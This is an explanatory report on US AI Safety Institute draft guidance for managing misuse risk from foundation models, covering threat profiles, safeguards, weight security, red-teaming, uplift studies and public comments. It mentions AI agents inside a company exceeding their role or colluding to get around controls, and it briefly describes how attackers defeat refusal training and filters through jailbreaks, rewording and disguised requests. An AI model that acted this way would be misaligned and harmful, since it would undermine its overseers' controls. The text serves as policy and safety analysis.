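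In Practice 1.2 the developer turns its forecast into threat profiles. One profile might describe a criminal gang that breaks into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. The developer divides the attack into steps: finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it, spreading through the network, locking the patient records and collecting the money. It then notes how much the model would help with each step. The model might help a great deal with finding the flaw and hardly at all with collecting the money. The developer would write a separate profile for a foreign government that used the same ability for spying, since its motives and resources are different.

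An attack missing from the list is likely to get no dedicated test or safeguard, so an omission here affects every later objective. CDT recommended independent experts for this work because employees have an interest in the result. It also recommended social scientists, who are better placed than engineers to study how attackers behave. Outside help has limits too, since governments keep much of what they know about chemical and biological weapons secret.

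Practice 1.3 combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. Suppose that, without the model, gangs make 100 attempts on hospitals a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is 100 × 0.10 × $5 million, or $50 million. If the model raised the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 12 percent, the loss would be $90 million, and the model would have added $40 million. If it raised the number of attempts to 300 instead of 150, the loss would be $180 million, and the model would have added $130 million, more than three times as much.

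Testing the model helps estimate the success rate but not the number of attempts. The institute also asks developers to account for physical barriers, such as access to materials. A software company will have to guess at much of this. One suggested record compares past risk assessments with what the proxy models actually led to, which would help show how good the guesses are. This is similar to the food laboratory's check against NIST's jar of peanut butter, except that the reference value arrives years later and may be incomplete.

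### Matching safeguards to abilities

Under Objective 2, the developer uses the forecast and the threat profiles to make a plan. For each worrying ability, it chooses mitigations and writes down why they should be enough. It also sets out the staff, money and time it will need, how it will test the model before release, and what it will do if the tests show the mitigations are inadequate. Planning early matters because a company that first thinks about security when the model is finished has to either delay the release or release the model unprotected.

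Appendix B of the draft gives a menu of mitigations in six groups:

- **Training.** Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to make it forget harmful knowledge ("unlearning"). They can also make it harder for someone to undo these measures by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data.
- **Detection and blocking.** Software around the model, backed by human reviewers, can spot misuse, block requests and suspend users.
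- **Limits on access.** A company can reserve risky features for users it has reason to trust, and restrict what its own employees can do with the model.
- **Staged release.** Access can start with a small audience. A developer can also offer the model through an API, where requests run on the company's servers, before publishing the weights (the model's parameters, which let anyone with enough computing power run it).
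- **Protection outside the model.** Developers can work with scientists on screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or with security professionals on fixing software flaws.
- **Stopping development.** The text under this heading is milder than the heading, and speaks of changing the development plan and "if necessary" delaying the model.

The institute warned that these measures vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should have evidence before relying on them. Refusal training, for instance, is vulnerable to jailbreaks. DNA screening works whichever model the attacker used, including a stolen one, but the AI developer has little control over it.

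In its comments on the draft's biological appendix, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) questioned how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk. It proposed adding groups to studies that measure how much a model helps people with a task, so that some participants would use versions with stronger safeguards than others. It also wanted the institute to link mitigations to levels of risk. Without such links, two companies with equally capable models could both follow Objective 2 on paper but choose very different protections.

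### Guarding the weights

Objective 3 concerns *unauthorized access*, in which someone steals a model's weights or otherwise gains access to the model, or to the means of recreating it, without permission. The institute distinguishes this from unauthorized use, in which a legitimate customer tricks the model into helping with something forbidden. The objective applies "if necessary", and it matters little for a model whose weights the developer has already published or one that would add no serious danger if stolen.

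In Practice 3.1 the developer estimates how likely theft of the model is and how much misuse risk it would add. The developer considers who might want the model, whether its own security meets standards such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53, and whether an employee might help an attacker. It can also hire people to try to break in. Practice 3.2 is to maintain security in proportion to that risk, for example by requiring two people to approve access to the weights or by limiting how much data can leave the company's network. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes can leave the network each day, copying the model out takes 20 days, which gives the company time to notice.

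This practice contains the strongest recommendation in the seven objectives. About a quarter of all the recommendations begin with "Consider", but this one does not. A developer that relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk should build the model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access. If it learns that the risk has grown, it should "adjust or halt further development until the risk of unauthorized access is adequately managed".

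Strict measures against theft are justified because a thief with the weights escapes the controls available to a company that runs a model on its own servers. The company can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. The thief can also remove the refusal training, and the company cannot get the copy back. Most of the protections under Objectives 5 and 6 therefore depend on preventing theft under Objective 3.

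Even so, the recommendation leaves the developer a lot of room. "Adjust" could mean a small change, and the company decides when it has managed the risk adequately. The institute did not say which attackers the security should withstand, though stopping a lone criminal is very different from stopping a foreign intelligence service. It also considered only people as insider threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) asked the AI Safety Institute to include the model itself as a possible insider threat, in case AI agents working inside a company exceed their assigned role or cooperate to get around controls. The think tank called this area of research underdeveloped.

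### Release, limit or delay

By Objective 5, a developer should have a model, a plan and the test results from Objective 4. It then puts safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk, and decides how to release the model.

*Residual risk* is the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 requests for help with an attack. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 differently worded requests has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one past the filter. If the company closes an account after five requests, the chance falls to about 5 percent per account, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 requests and has the same 63 percent chance overall. Because residual risk depends on who can open an account and how quickly the company reacts, as well as on the filter, the institute asks for a separate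 assessment of each planned deployment.

A *margin of safety* allows for the chance that the risk estimate is too low, since testers have limited time, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available and can share what works. The institute suggests a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain. If *R* is the estimated residual risk, *m* the margin and *T* the most risk the company will accept, the natural rule is to release the model only if *R* + *m* ≤ *T*.

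The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft placed the margin between the estimated risk and the company's risk tolerance, as in this rule. The second draft places it between the estimated risk and the risk the model will pose in the real world. The margin still corrects *R*, but the recommendation no longer mentions a tolerance *T* that the corrected figure should stay under.

If the developer cannot adequately manage the risk, the institute wants it to consider modifying or delaying the release. The developer could add safeguards, spend more time estimating the risk, or give access to fewer people. A limited release that is not itself dangerous also provides evidence about real use.

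Publishing a model's weights is the hardest release choice to reverse, so a trial period behind an API is a developer's main chance to discover a mistake first. MIRI wanted developers of powerful models, when uncertainty about the models' abilities made it necessary, to release them only in ways they could undo. The institute did not go that far, and NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, stressed support for trustworthy open models as well as closed ones.

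### The missing limit

The institute did not state in any of the seven objectives how much risk is too much. The developer applies its own *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is prepared to accept, and the draft's glossary does not define the term. Other industries have numerical thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

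The best argument for leaving such a number out is that nobody could tell whether a model met it. MIRI suggested, as an example, that a company should not release a model if the release has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to more than 1,000 deaths. By the 3/*n* rule from the face recognition tests, showing from experience alone that a model met this limit would take some 3,000 comparable releases without a disaster. MIRI conceded that the field had no good way to determine whether a model had crossed such a limit. For the most severe risks, it wanted an independently assessed safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in its setting.

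Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), who commented on the first draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, also thought risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They recommended *capability thresholds* instead. A company might decide, for example, that a model needs certain safeguards before release if it can break into a realistic test network unaided. Testers can check whether a model meets such a threshold much more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. The developer would still have to set the threshold in advance.

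NIST's role is another reason for the silence. How much danger the public should accept in exchange for a useful product is a value judgment that belongs more to legislators or regulators than to a measurement agency. NIST had followed the same division of labor with face recognition software.

The best argument against the choice is that a company that earns money from a release decides how much risk strangers will bear. It could adopt a very generous tolerance, follow all 20 practices, keep excellent records, and still demonstrate only that it had stayed within a limit it chose itself. MIRI said that developers should not set these limits alone and that qualified third parties should ideally set or approve them. Koessler and her coauthors called regulators "the most legitimate actors" for the task. They also argued that fixing a limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning, but acknowledged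 that it gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI had not stated the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. This is one company and one scoring scheme, but it fits the worry that companies left to themselves may keep their tolerances vague.

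The case against NIST choosing a number seems strong, but it is a much weaker reason not to ask each developer to write down its own limit. The first draft had asked developers to do this, and allowed them to revise the limit as expected benefits changed. The trade association SIIA (2024) responded that the immature science also affected a company's ability to develop its own tolerance. That may be true, but a company still has to decide whether to release the model even if it cannot say how much risk is too much.

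Under Objective 2 of the second draft, developers need only consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". Under Objective 5, the suggested record of a release decision includes the developer's reasons for concluding that the risk was within those tolerances. An auditor may have no earlier statement of the tolerances to compare with this record, so a company could set its tolerances after seeing the test results.

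### After release

Objective 6 covers what a developer does once people are using the model. Practice 6.1 covers monitoring, and the institute suggests using inexpensive automated checks first and human reviewers afterwards. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a model and 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 95 percent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A second automated check can reduce the number of flagged conversations before any person reads private messages.

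CDT thought the institute should say more about privacy and recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymized, combined information about what users ask. Such summaries can reveal a new kind of misuse, but a company that wants to stop a particular attacker will eventually have to look at an individual account. Monitoring also works only where the developer or a partner runs the model. For published weights, the draft's suggestions are essentially to collect reports of misuse and work with the websites that host copies.

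Practice 6.2 is to prepare a response to misuse, with clear responsibilities and, for riskier models, drills. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed another practice, studying misuse that escaped detection and revising the defenses accordingly. The draft already recommends testing detection systems periodically, including with red teams, so the gap is narrower than the proposal implies. But a review of real failures would show methods of misuse that the red teams hadn't thought of.

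The other three practices concern people who find problems. Under Practice 6.3, the company sets up channels for reports and protects the people who make them, including its own employees. Practice 6.4 is a *safe harbor*, a promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Researchers need this promise because testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service. The protection depends on the company keeping its promise, and the company writes the rules that define good faith. The company may also give vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Practice 6.5 is to pay people who discover flaws, as software companies do.

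Under Objective 7, the developer should publish a transparency report describing its tests and their results, its safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, and how it makes release decisions. The institute suggests updating the report with each major new version. The developer should also share more detailed information with other companies where appropriate, and report confirmed cases of misuse to other developers and to AI incident databases.

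Unlike in NIST's face recognition tests, the developer here assesses its own work, and under Practice 7.3 it also defines which events count as reportable misuse. It has legitimate grounds for leaving things out, since a precise account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a developer left something out for security or to avoid embarrassment, so the institute's recommendation to share evaluation methods as well as results is probably the most valuable part of the objective, because it lets another laboratory at least try to repeat the test.

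### Everyone besides the developer

The institute wrote the draft mainly for a model's original developer, which knows the most about how the model works and decides how to make it available. In Section 3, the institute suggests roles for eight other groups.

| Group | Suggested role |
|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect weights and other sensitive material with physical and digital security suited to the risk |
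| Hosting platforms for models and datasets | Write terms of service that discourage misuse, look for violations and report them |
| Companies that adapt models or build products on them | Start from the developer's information, then manage the risks of their own product |
| App stores and other distribution platforms | Set terms of service, add safeguards where users run models directly, and report misuse |
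| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Test models, check developers' practices and help define standards |
| Academics and other outside researchers | Develop better safeguards and better ways to measure risk |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law and strengthen society's defenses |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws |

Most of these groups depend on what the developer tells them. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot easily find out which dangerous abilities it has inherited, and fine-tuning the model may weaken safeguards that the developer tested, so the company needs the information that Objective 7 asks developers to share. Evaluators also need access to the model, and ideally to a version without safeguards, but the draft gives them no way to require either.

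A hosting platform can remove a model that someone has altered for harmful purposes without asking the original developer, though it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. CDT suggested that platforms such as Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models, could also set expectations for documenting misuse risk, as they had already done for the summaries that accompany models. Platforms can require this documentation before listing a model, which NIST cannot do.

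## How the draft asks developers to measure misuse risk

Objective 4 comes between planning safeguards and deciding how to release a model. Under Practice 4.1, a developer measures what the model can do, and under Practice 4.2, the developer tests whether someone could get the model to do those things despite the safeguards. A developer needs both measurements because a model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out for someone who gets past the refusals.

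The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended testing during training, after training, and when the developer builds the model into a product. For each threat profile, the developer should record the tasks it used and the results, and describe the method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It should also explain how the tasks relate to the feared harm and what remains uncertain. Appendix C of the second draft lists the kinds of tests. Appendices D and E apply the method to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks.

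### What the model adds

The quantity a developer is trying to estimate is marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with existing tools

Existing tools include search engines, textbooks, hacking software and the AI models that people can already use. Appendix E gives a cybercrime example in which a model automates a task that takes 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If that kind of attack now causes damage *B* each year, the damage rises to 1.25*B* and the marginal risk is 0.25*B*. The developer starts from damage that others have recorded and does not have to guess the probability of each attack.

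The institute warned that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The increase would be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into than the usual ones, or larger if cheaper attacks attract new attackers. A model can also raise the success rate of each attack, or let people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks. For rare disasters, the institute suggested multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, the marginal risk would be $50 million a year.

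The result depends heavily on which existing tools the developer chooses for comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a model already available, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Participants worked on paper, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material help, although it acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. A small sample is weak evidence that there is no effect. To learn whether either model helps at all, a developer needs a comparison group that uses neither.

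Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable, since withholding it prevents little if attackers can use something equally good. But the institute did not fix a date for the baseline, and small increases add up. If each of ten successive models made attackers 10 percent more successful than the one before, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, and attackers would end up 2.6 times as successful as at the start.

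### Cheap tests first

The institute suggested that developers begin with automated or other inexpensive tests. If these indicate that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can stop. If they are inconclusive or worrying, the developer moves on to slower and more precise measurements. This saves money, since a computer can mark a thousand questions in minutes and a laboratory study takes months. It also makes a false all-clear more serious than a false alarm, because a false all-clear ends the testing instead of prompting more. In Appendix D the institute advised developers to minimize false negatives and to err on the side of caution when results conflict.

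Appendix C sorts tests by five characteristics.

| Characteristic | Options |
|---|---|
| Setting | Questions; questions with software tools; a computer system; conversation with people; a physical setting such as a laboratory; a simulation of one |
| Grading | A known correct answer; an expert's or an AI system's judgment against a rubric; a measured effect, such as whether a program runs |
| Who does the task | The model alone; a person using the model |
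| Conclusion | How well the model performs at something close to real misuse; how well it performs compared with another model or with people |
| Relation to the misuse | Nearly the same task; a safe substitute; one step of the task; a task needing similar skills; a simpler task |

Tests generally become more realistic and more expensive as they move from questions toward laboratory work. The grading method affects how well others can reproduce the result. The institute noted that an AI grader can introduce further error. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, recommends checking the agent's output with a program rather than a human or AI grader. That works for a DNA sequence or a piece of code, but much less well for judging whether instructions would be useful to a terrorist.

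An *uplift study* compares people who have the model with people who don't. The institute considered this the only directly meaningful measure for tasks that do not divide neatly between the person and the model. A model's score on its own can understate or overstate how much it helps someone, depending on whether that person can spot and correct its mistakes.

### Getting the model's best performance

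A test result depends on both the model and how hard the testers tried. The institute therefore recommended *elicitation*, which means getting the best performance out of a model by improving its instructions, building better software around it, or training it further. Attackers will use the same methods. Appendix E suggests trying out these improvements on one set of tasks and scoring the model on a separate set, so that testers do not tune the model to the tasks used for scoring.

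Repeated attempts matter here, as they do with filters. A model that finds a flaw in a program on 10 percent of its attempts will find it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 percent of the time. The 65 percent figure is relevant when attackers can check each result on their own computer, but the 10 percent figure is more appropriate when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

Testers will usually have less time and money than the most dangerous attackers. The institute asked developers to account for this gap when interpreting results and to make up for it in red-teaming by giving testers advantages, such as fuller access to the model or a difficult task already divided into pieces. It also asked for red teams that know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would, have the right expertise, are independent of the developer and are rewarded for succeeding. Practice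 4.2 includes finding the least access a team needs to reach its goal, because safeguards that hold against an ordinary customer may fail against someone who can retrain the model.

The developer should also keep test questions out of the training data and measure any overlap. Otherwise a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. The problem is common in cybersecurity because hacking competitions publish their challenges and contestants publish the solutions, and an agent with internet access might look them up. Appendix E recommends using private test questions and respecting *canary strings*, unique text that test makers insert in a file so that developers can recognize the file and leave it out of training.

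Memorized answers make a model look more capable than it is, which can hide an increase in risk when developers compare it with a newer model. Suppose an older model solved 14 of 40 hacking challenges, five of them from memory, and a new model solved 14 without having seen any of them before. The scores are equal, but the new model is better at hacking.

### Why a proxy task must be easy

Developers cannot ethically test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so they use a *proxy task*, a safer task that stands in for the harmful one. The institute's rule for red-teaming is that a proxy task should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. Someone who fails such a task would also fail to cause the real harm, but someone who succeeds might still be unable to cause it.

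Let *p* be the chance that a team succeeds at the proxy task and *h* the chance that it succeeds at the harmful one. If the proxy task is at least as easy as the harmful one, then *h* ≤ *p*, and any upper limit on *p* is also an upper limit on *h*. If a team fails at the proxy task in 30 independent attempts, the 3/*n* rule puts *p* below about 10 percent, so *h* is below about 10 percent as well. If the proxy task is harder, *h* could be larger than *p*, and 30 failures would put no upper limit on *h*. Success at the proxy task puts no lower limit on *h*, so it is only a reason for the developer to run a more demanding test.

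A comparison between a red team's task and a real attacker's has to include the safeguards. If the red team asks openly about weapons, a filter may stop it every time, while an attacker who disguises the same request as schoolwork would get through. The red team's task would then be harder than the attacker's, even if the science was identical.

Appendix C extends the same reasoning to single steps and simpler tasks. If an attack has five steps and a model can complete one of them only 2 percent of the time, it cannot complete the whole attack unaided more than 2 percent of the time. But a criminal who can do that step without help may still benefit from the model on the other four, so weakness at one step shows that a model poses little risk only if attackers would need the model for that step.

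The rule also depends on someone knowing which of two tasks is easier, and people tend to judge this by what is easy for humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models as having "jagged capabilities", meaning they do well at some hard tasks and badly at some easy ones. A model could therefore fail a task that experts consider simple and still manage the one they consider difficult. The institute suggested asking several independent experts about such assumptions, but this is more likely to catch one expert's mistake than a mistake the whole profession shares.

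### Applying the method to biology and cyberattacks

Appendix D describes four types of evaluation for chemical and biological risks. *Automated benchmarks* are sets of hundreds or thousands of questions. *Assistant task evaluations* have the model write guidance for a specific task, which experts usually grade. In *expert assessment*, specialists question the model and judge how useful its answers would be to someone with bad intentions. *Uplift studies* may involve only computer work, cover a whole plan on paper, or take place in a laboratory.

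The institute regarded laboratory work close to the real task as the most reliable evidence, but also as expensive and potentially dangerous. As alternatives, it recommended using a comparable safe task, such as work with a harmless virus, or comparing the new model with one whose risks people already understand. The draft's example of that comparison is confusing. Laboratory studies have found that model A gives "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis", and the draft clears model B because it scores significantly lower. Model B could score lower than model A and still be dangerous. The comparison would support clearing model B if the studies had found that model A gave too little help to matter.

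The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported these alternatives but wanted the institute to recommend outright that developers not run realistic tests with dangerous, transmissible agents. It worried that such tests could cause accidents or leave behind written protocols that someone could misuse. It also feared that developers might feel pressure to run them to confirm a red team's findings.

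Starting with easy tests was already working poorly for biology when the second draft appeared. The institute wrote in Appendix D that tasks simpler than the misuse are often of limited use because leading models match human experts on them. Once a model passes every easy test, those tests cannot rule out misuse risk, and the developer needs the expensive ones.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test more directly. A model can attack real software on an isolated computer without harming anyone, and a program can check whether the attack succeeded. Appendix E calls this *direct measurement*. Examples include finding known flaws in code and moving through a simulated company network. Tests of a model's ability to trick people are less developed because they require human participants.

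Appendix E also describes *performance comparisons*, which often use the competition challenges that the US institute gave to Claude and o1. These are puzzles, smaller and simpler than real software, and designed to be solvable and fun. The institute thought a score on them did not translate directly into an ability to attack real systems. However, if a new model does worse than models already available to everyone, that is some evidence that it adds little risk. A model that fails at challenges an expert can solve quickly will probably also fail at work that takes an expert far longer.

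The choice of cyber tests also depends on their breadth and depth. *Breadth* is how much of the range of real attacks the tests cover. It matters because a model that is good at finding memory errors may not be good at finding design flaws in login systems. *Depth* is whether the tests include enough difficult tasks to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A test on which every model scores 100 percent can't do this. The institute suggested recording how long each task takes human experts, which gives developers a common scale of difficulty.

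### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of the kind Appendix D describes took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

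For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it to 2.6 times what it would be without AI.

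The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

Hong and colleagues then fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. Multiplying 1.42 across several tasks would not give the effect on all of them, since the same model's estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.32.

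The people with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others, though even that difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The institute had warned in Appendix D that counting only completed tasks can miss important changes, and suggested also measuring speed and success at individual stages.

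### What a developer could conclude from the trial

If a developer of one of these models were following the draft, the trial would be strong evidence by the standards of Appendix C, because it measured physical results, used people as well as models, and kept the models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The participants match one of the threat profiles in Appendix D, a lone actor with limited expertise.

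The proxy-task rule applies fairly well because the work was easier than a complete project would be. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, kept the tasks separate, and simplified some of them. Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent succeeded, and the true rate could be as high as about 13 percent. The developer could reasonably conclude that novices with these models and eight weeks would seldom manage the harder real task, and that the models probably did not make novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

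The trial was too small to rule out that the models gave substantial help. Its result also would not cover other attackers, since a trained biologist might recognize a wrong answer that a novice would follow. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users. It suggests that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start with more ability, but that even modest gains by these groups could matter more. Hong and colleagues said their own results may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case.

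The developer would also have trouble applying the result to its next model. If the new model scored no better on suitable tests than the ones in the trial, the developer could argue that it was no more helpful, but a leading company's new model usually scores better. How much that matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill and practical judgment, which biologists call *tacit knowledge*, a better chatbot might not change much. The participants' ratings fit this explanation, since both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

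In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 advise more accurately. Hong and colleagues had also reported wrong answers on the DNA task. Better models remove the barrier of wrong advice, so a reassuring result from 2025 may not hold for long. Only another laboratory trial could test whether accurate advice improves novices' results. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

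Finally, the trial did not measure the risk of an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a hypothetical repeat of the study in which AI made novices five times as successful. This is an opinion, but it illustrates how much of the risk lies outside the laboratory skills that the trial measured.

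### How much weight the measurements can bear

The institute listed seven challenges in managing misuse risk. It did not say whether each would raise or lower a developer's risk estimate, but its descriptions usually imply which.

| Challenge | Problem for measurement | Likely error in the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models are general-purpose | Developers test only the uses they have thought of | Too low |
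| A model is only one element of the risk | An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to cause harm | Too high, if the developer relies on test scores |
| Dangerous abilities are hard to predict | A forecast made before training may be wrong | Either way |
| Attackers are hard to imitate | Testers may lack an attacker's time, resources or willingness to do harm | Usually too low |
| Results may not carry over to the real world | A good score on a cheap test may not survive a realistic one | Often too high |
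| Expertise is scarce | Developers may choose or grade the tasks badly | Either way |
| Safeguards are brittle | Someone may find a new way around them after the test | Too low |

Tests can overestimate or underestimate misuse risk, so a developer cannot correct for the errors by treating every result as an underestimate. A margin of safety can allow only for errors whose rough size the developer knows. The developer might delay a useful model because of a benchmark score that means little in practice, then release another with a dangerous use that nobody had thought to test.

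*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) judges AI tests with terms psychologists use for tests of people. *Content validity* is whether a test covers everything it is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to measure. *Criterion validity* is whether the score agrees with outside evidence, such as how the system performs in real use. Appendix C's comparison between a test and the misuse it stands for addresses content validity. The institute addressed criterion validity by recommending that developers compare test results with what happened after similar models came out.

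The Cambridge trial is a rare outside check on biology benchmarks, which predicted its results poorly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published reflections by one of the trial's senior researchers, who noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices with access to o3 and similar models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than the control group. Hong and colleagues suggested that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or whether the answer is right. They also thought better training might have helped participants get more out of the models.

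Studies that claim to measure uplift can give very different numbers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In one, 57 novices working only on computers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. Others are laboratory studies with eight and ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly, because answering questions, planning an experiment and carrying it out are different tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, in which AI gives large gains in information but small, uncertain gains across a complete sequence of tasks.

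These findings are mostly reassuring about benchmark results for novices. Other evidence is less reassuring about the institute's plan to use inexpensive tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance depends so much on the questions and instructions used that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. A developer can be fairly confident in a comparison between two models given the same tests under the same conditions. It has much less reason to be confident that a model cannot help with a weapon, and almost none to be confident in a precise probability of disaster.

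Measurements of cyber risk are more likely to improve than those of chemical and biological risk, because real cyberattacks are frequent and companies, insurers and governments record many of the losses. A developer can compare its forecast with what happened the following year. The institute noted that historical data on chemical and biological attacks are limited, which leaves developers with very little to check their estimates against.

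## What commenters said of the first draft, and what the second draft changed

The institute released the first draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register on 8 August, 32 days before the deadline. The notice listed five optional questions about the practical obstacles to meeting the objectives, how misuse risk varies with the way a company releases a model, the use of real-world monitoring, documentation that protects trade secrets, and cooperation along the supply chain. Commenters could also propose adding or deleting objectives.

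NIST refused confidential submissions and promised to post every relevant comment. A company that wanted to explain why a safeguard was impractical for its own model would have had to do so where its competitors could read it, which probably led companies to keep their comments general.

NIST later reported feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It may have received fewer documents than that, because several experts could sign one comment. The Centre for the Governance of AI's comment, for example, had five authors.

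The leading AI laboratories commented jointly through the Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit whose members then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its comment covered points on which they agreed, so it is a poor guide to their differences. Meta published the weights of its main models and OpenAI did not, and the Forum took no position on when a developer should do so. Laboratories could also comment individually.

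SIIA, the software trade association, commented on behalf of nearly 400 member companies. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, sent a detailed response. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford also commented, as did a range of think tanks and advocacy groups. Some commenters could also reach the institute through its consortium. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) were members, and Jonas Schuett, who led the Centre's comment, sat on the consortium task force that SIIA wanted the institute to consult before finishing the document.

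### Practices ahead of the science

SIIA welcomed the draft as a first step but thought the institute was recommending things nobody yet knew how to do. SIIA asked the institute to provide technical guidance on every practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where no such guidance existed.

SIIA, a trade association, was concerned about the labels in the voluntary document because lawmakers had begun to write NIST's advice into law. It cited Colorado's AI act as an example. A regulator could later require a practice that was infeasible when NIST suggested it. SIIA also feared that people would read "adequately managed" in Objective 5 as meaning no chance of harm. The first draft didn't support that reading, since it measured adequacy against the company's own risk tolerance, but a jury might still adopt it after a disaster.

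The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft defined an objective as "an aspirational outcome". SIIA wanted to see the word "aspirational" more often, but the second draft oddly changed the definition to "a target outcome". It did add a note, though, that the state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully, in which case the practices may serve mainly to help developers make progress.

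The note weakened the text and gave developers little information. SIIA's labels would have shown them which practices rested on established methods. The note applies equally to all seven objectives, so a developer that falls short on any of them can cite it.

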